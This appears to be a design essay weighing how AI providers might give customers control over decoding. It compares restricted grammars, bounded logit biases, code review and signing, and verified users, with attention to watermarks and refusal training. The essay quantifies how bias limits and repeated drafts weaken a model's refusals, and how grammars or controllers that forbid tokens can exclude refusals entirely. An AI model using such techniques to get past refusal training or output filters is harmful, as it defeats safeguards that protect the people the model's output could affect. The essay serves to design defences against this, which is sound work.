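A provider could give customers more control without letting a program run the whole decoding loop.

| Design | What it preserves | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted language | Provider's sampling, watermark and secrecy of probabilities | No custom search or cache management |
| Program proposes, provider samples | Watermark, secrecy of probabilities and, with tight limits, some of the effect of refusal training | Weak control over format |
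| Review and signing | Some protection from harmful or careless code | Reviewers' time and slower updates |
| Verified users | Accountability for misuse | Screening, and the exclusion of some legitimate users |

A provider can let customers control the output through a restricted language, without running their code, as OpenAI does with its grammars. The provider could gradually add other operations to the language, such as "write three drafts and return the shortest". It would write and test each operation itself, much as the research service NDIF originally did with its graphs of known operations.

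Customers would have to wait for the provider to add what they need. Complicated rules can also make the output worse. OpenAI warns that a model under an unsuitable grammar may drift into long or repetitive text that fits the grammar but has the wrong meaning. A grammar can also exclude refusals, so this design protects refusal training only if the model can refuse outside the grammar.

**Programs that propose.** In this design, the program never receives the probabilities. It reads the text so far and submits a list of tokens to encourage or discourage. The server limits the size of each adjustment, applies it to the logits and draws the token:

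$$q_i \propto p_i e^{b_i}, \qquad -B \leq b_i \leq B$$

Here $p_i$ is the model's probability for token $i$, $b_i$ is the program's adjustment and $B$ is the provider's limit. At each step, the program can change the odds between two groups of tokens by a factor of at most $e^{2B}$.

Suppose the model has a 99% chance of starting a refusal. A program can reduce this to about 93% with a limit of 1, or about 20% with a limit of 3. The smaller limit keeps most of the effect of training in a single draft, but over ten independent drafts there would be about an even chance that at least one doesn't start with a refusal, so the provider would have to limit the number of drafts too. It would also need to keep its output classifier, because a program can adjust the probabilities at every later token.

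A limit of 1 would give customers too little control for many honest uses. A customer who needs a closing bracket would get it only if the model already gave it a fairly high probability. The provider could add a schema for such cases, but the schema would need its own way for the model to refuse. Microsoft's AICI is close to this design, but the limit would be meaningless unless the provider stopped AICI's controllers from forbidding tokens completely or inserting fixed text.

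The customer would submit source code, and the provider would read it, compile it and sign it with a secret key. The server would run only programs with a valid signature, and any change to the code would require a new signature. Reviewers could reject a program that writes fixed text into replies or calls a website it doesn't need.

Manual review would be expensive for programs that change often. If customers submitted 500 new versions a day and each took half an hour to review, the provider would need about 31 full-time reviewers. Automated review would take less time, but a hostile customer could keep changing a program until it passed. Reviewers would also have to reject programs that accept new code after launch, because the program's signature wouldn't cover the new code.

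Reviewing a small library of programs would be more practical. Customers could choose a program and supply settings within fixed limits, as they can with the processors already installed on a vLLM server. They couldn't write their own programs, but each review could serve thousands of customers.

Organisations that do legitimate security work, such as penetration testing (attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses), can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program for reduced restrictions on that work. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.2 only to organisations that have passed one of its verification programmes.

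Verified customers haven't regained control over decoding. Anthropic's checks determine who may use a model and for what kind of work, but in its migration guide, Anthropic applies the same rules to Mythos 5.2 as to Fable 5.2, which is open to all customers. Both models reject prefills and forced tool calls.

If a provider extended verification to decoding programs, it would know whom to hold responsible. It could require a contract, limit the program to an agreed purpose and watch it more closely. But knowing a customer's identity doesn't stop their program from overriding a refusal, so the provider would still need filters and monitoring. Someone might steal a verified customer's access key. In November, Anthropic began testing a feature that lets organisations list the network addresses their keys will work from, which makes a stolen key less useful.

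Screening can exclude capable people who work alone or for small organisations. It is also awkward for audits, because the provider decides who may examine its own model. An outside body could choose the auditors instead, while the provider kept control of the technical limits.

Providers could sensibly start by allowing custom decoding programs on older models. Anthropic already keeps Claude Opus 4.1 available after its retirement through its researcher programme, and misuse of a model that newer ones have surpassed would usually add less danger. Researchers could measure how often an older model still refuses when a program searches through its possible outputs, and whether filters still work, before a provider allowed these programs on a current model.
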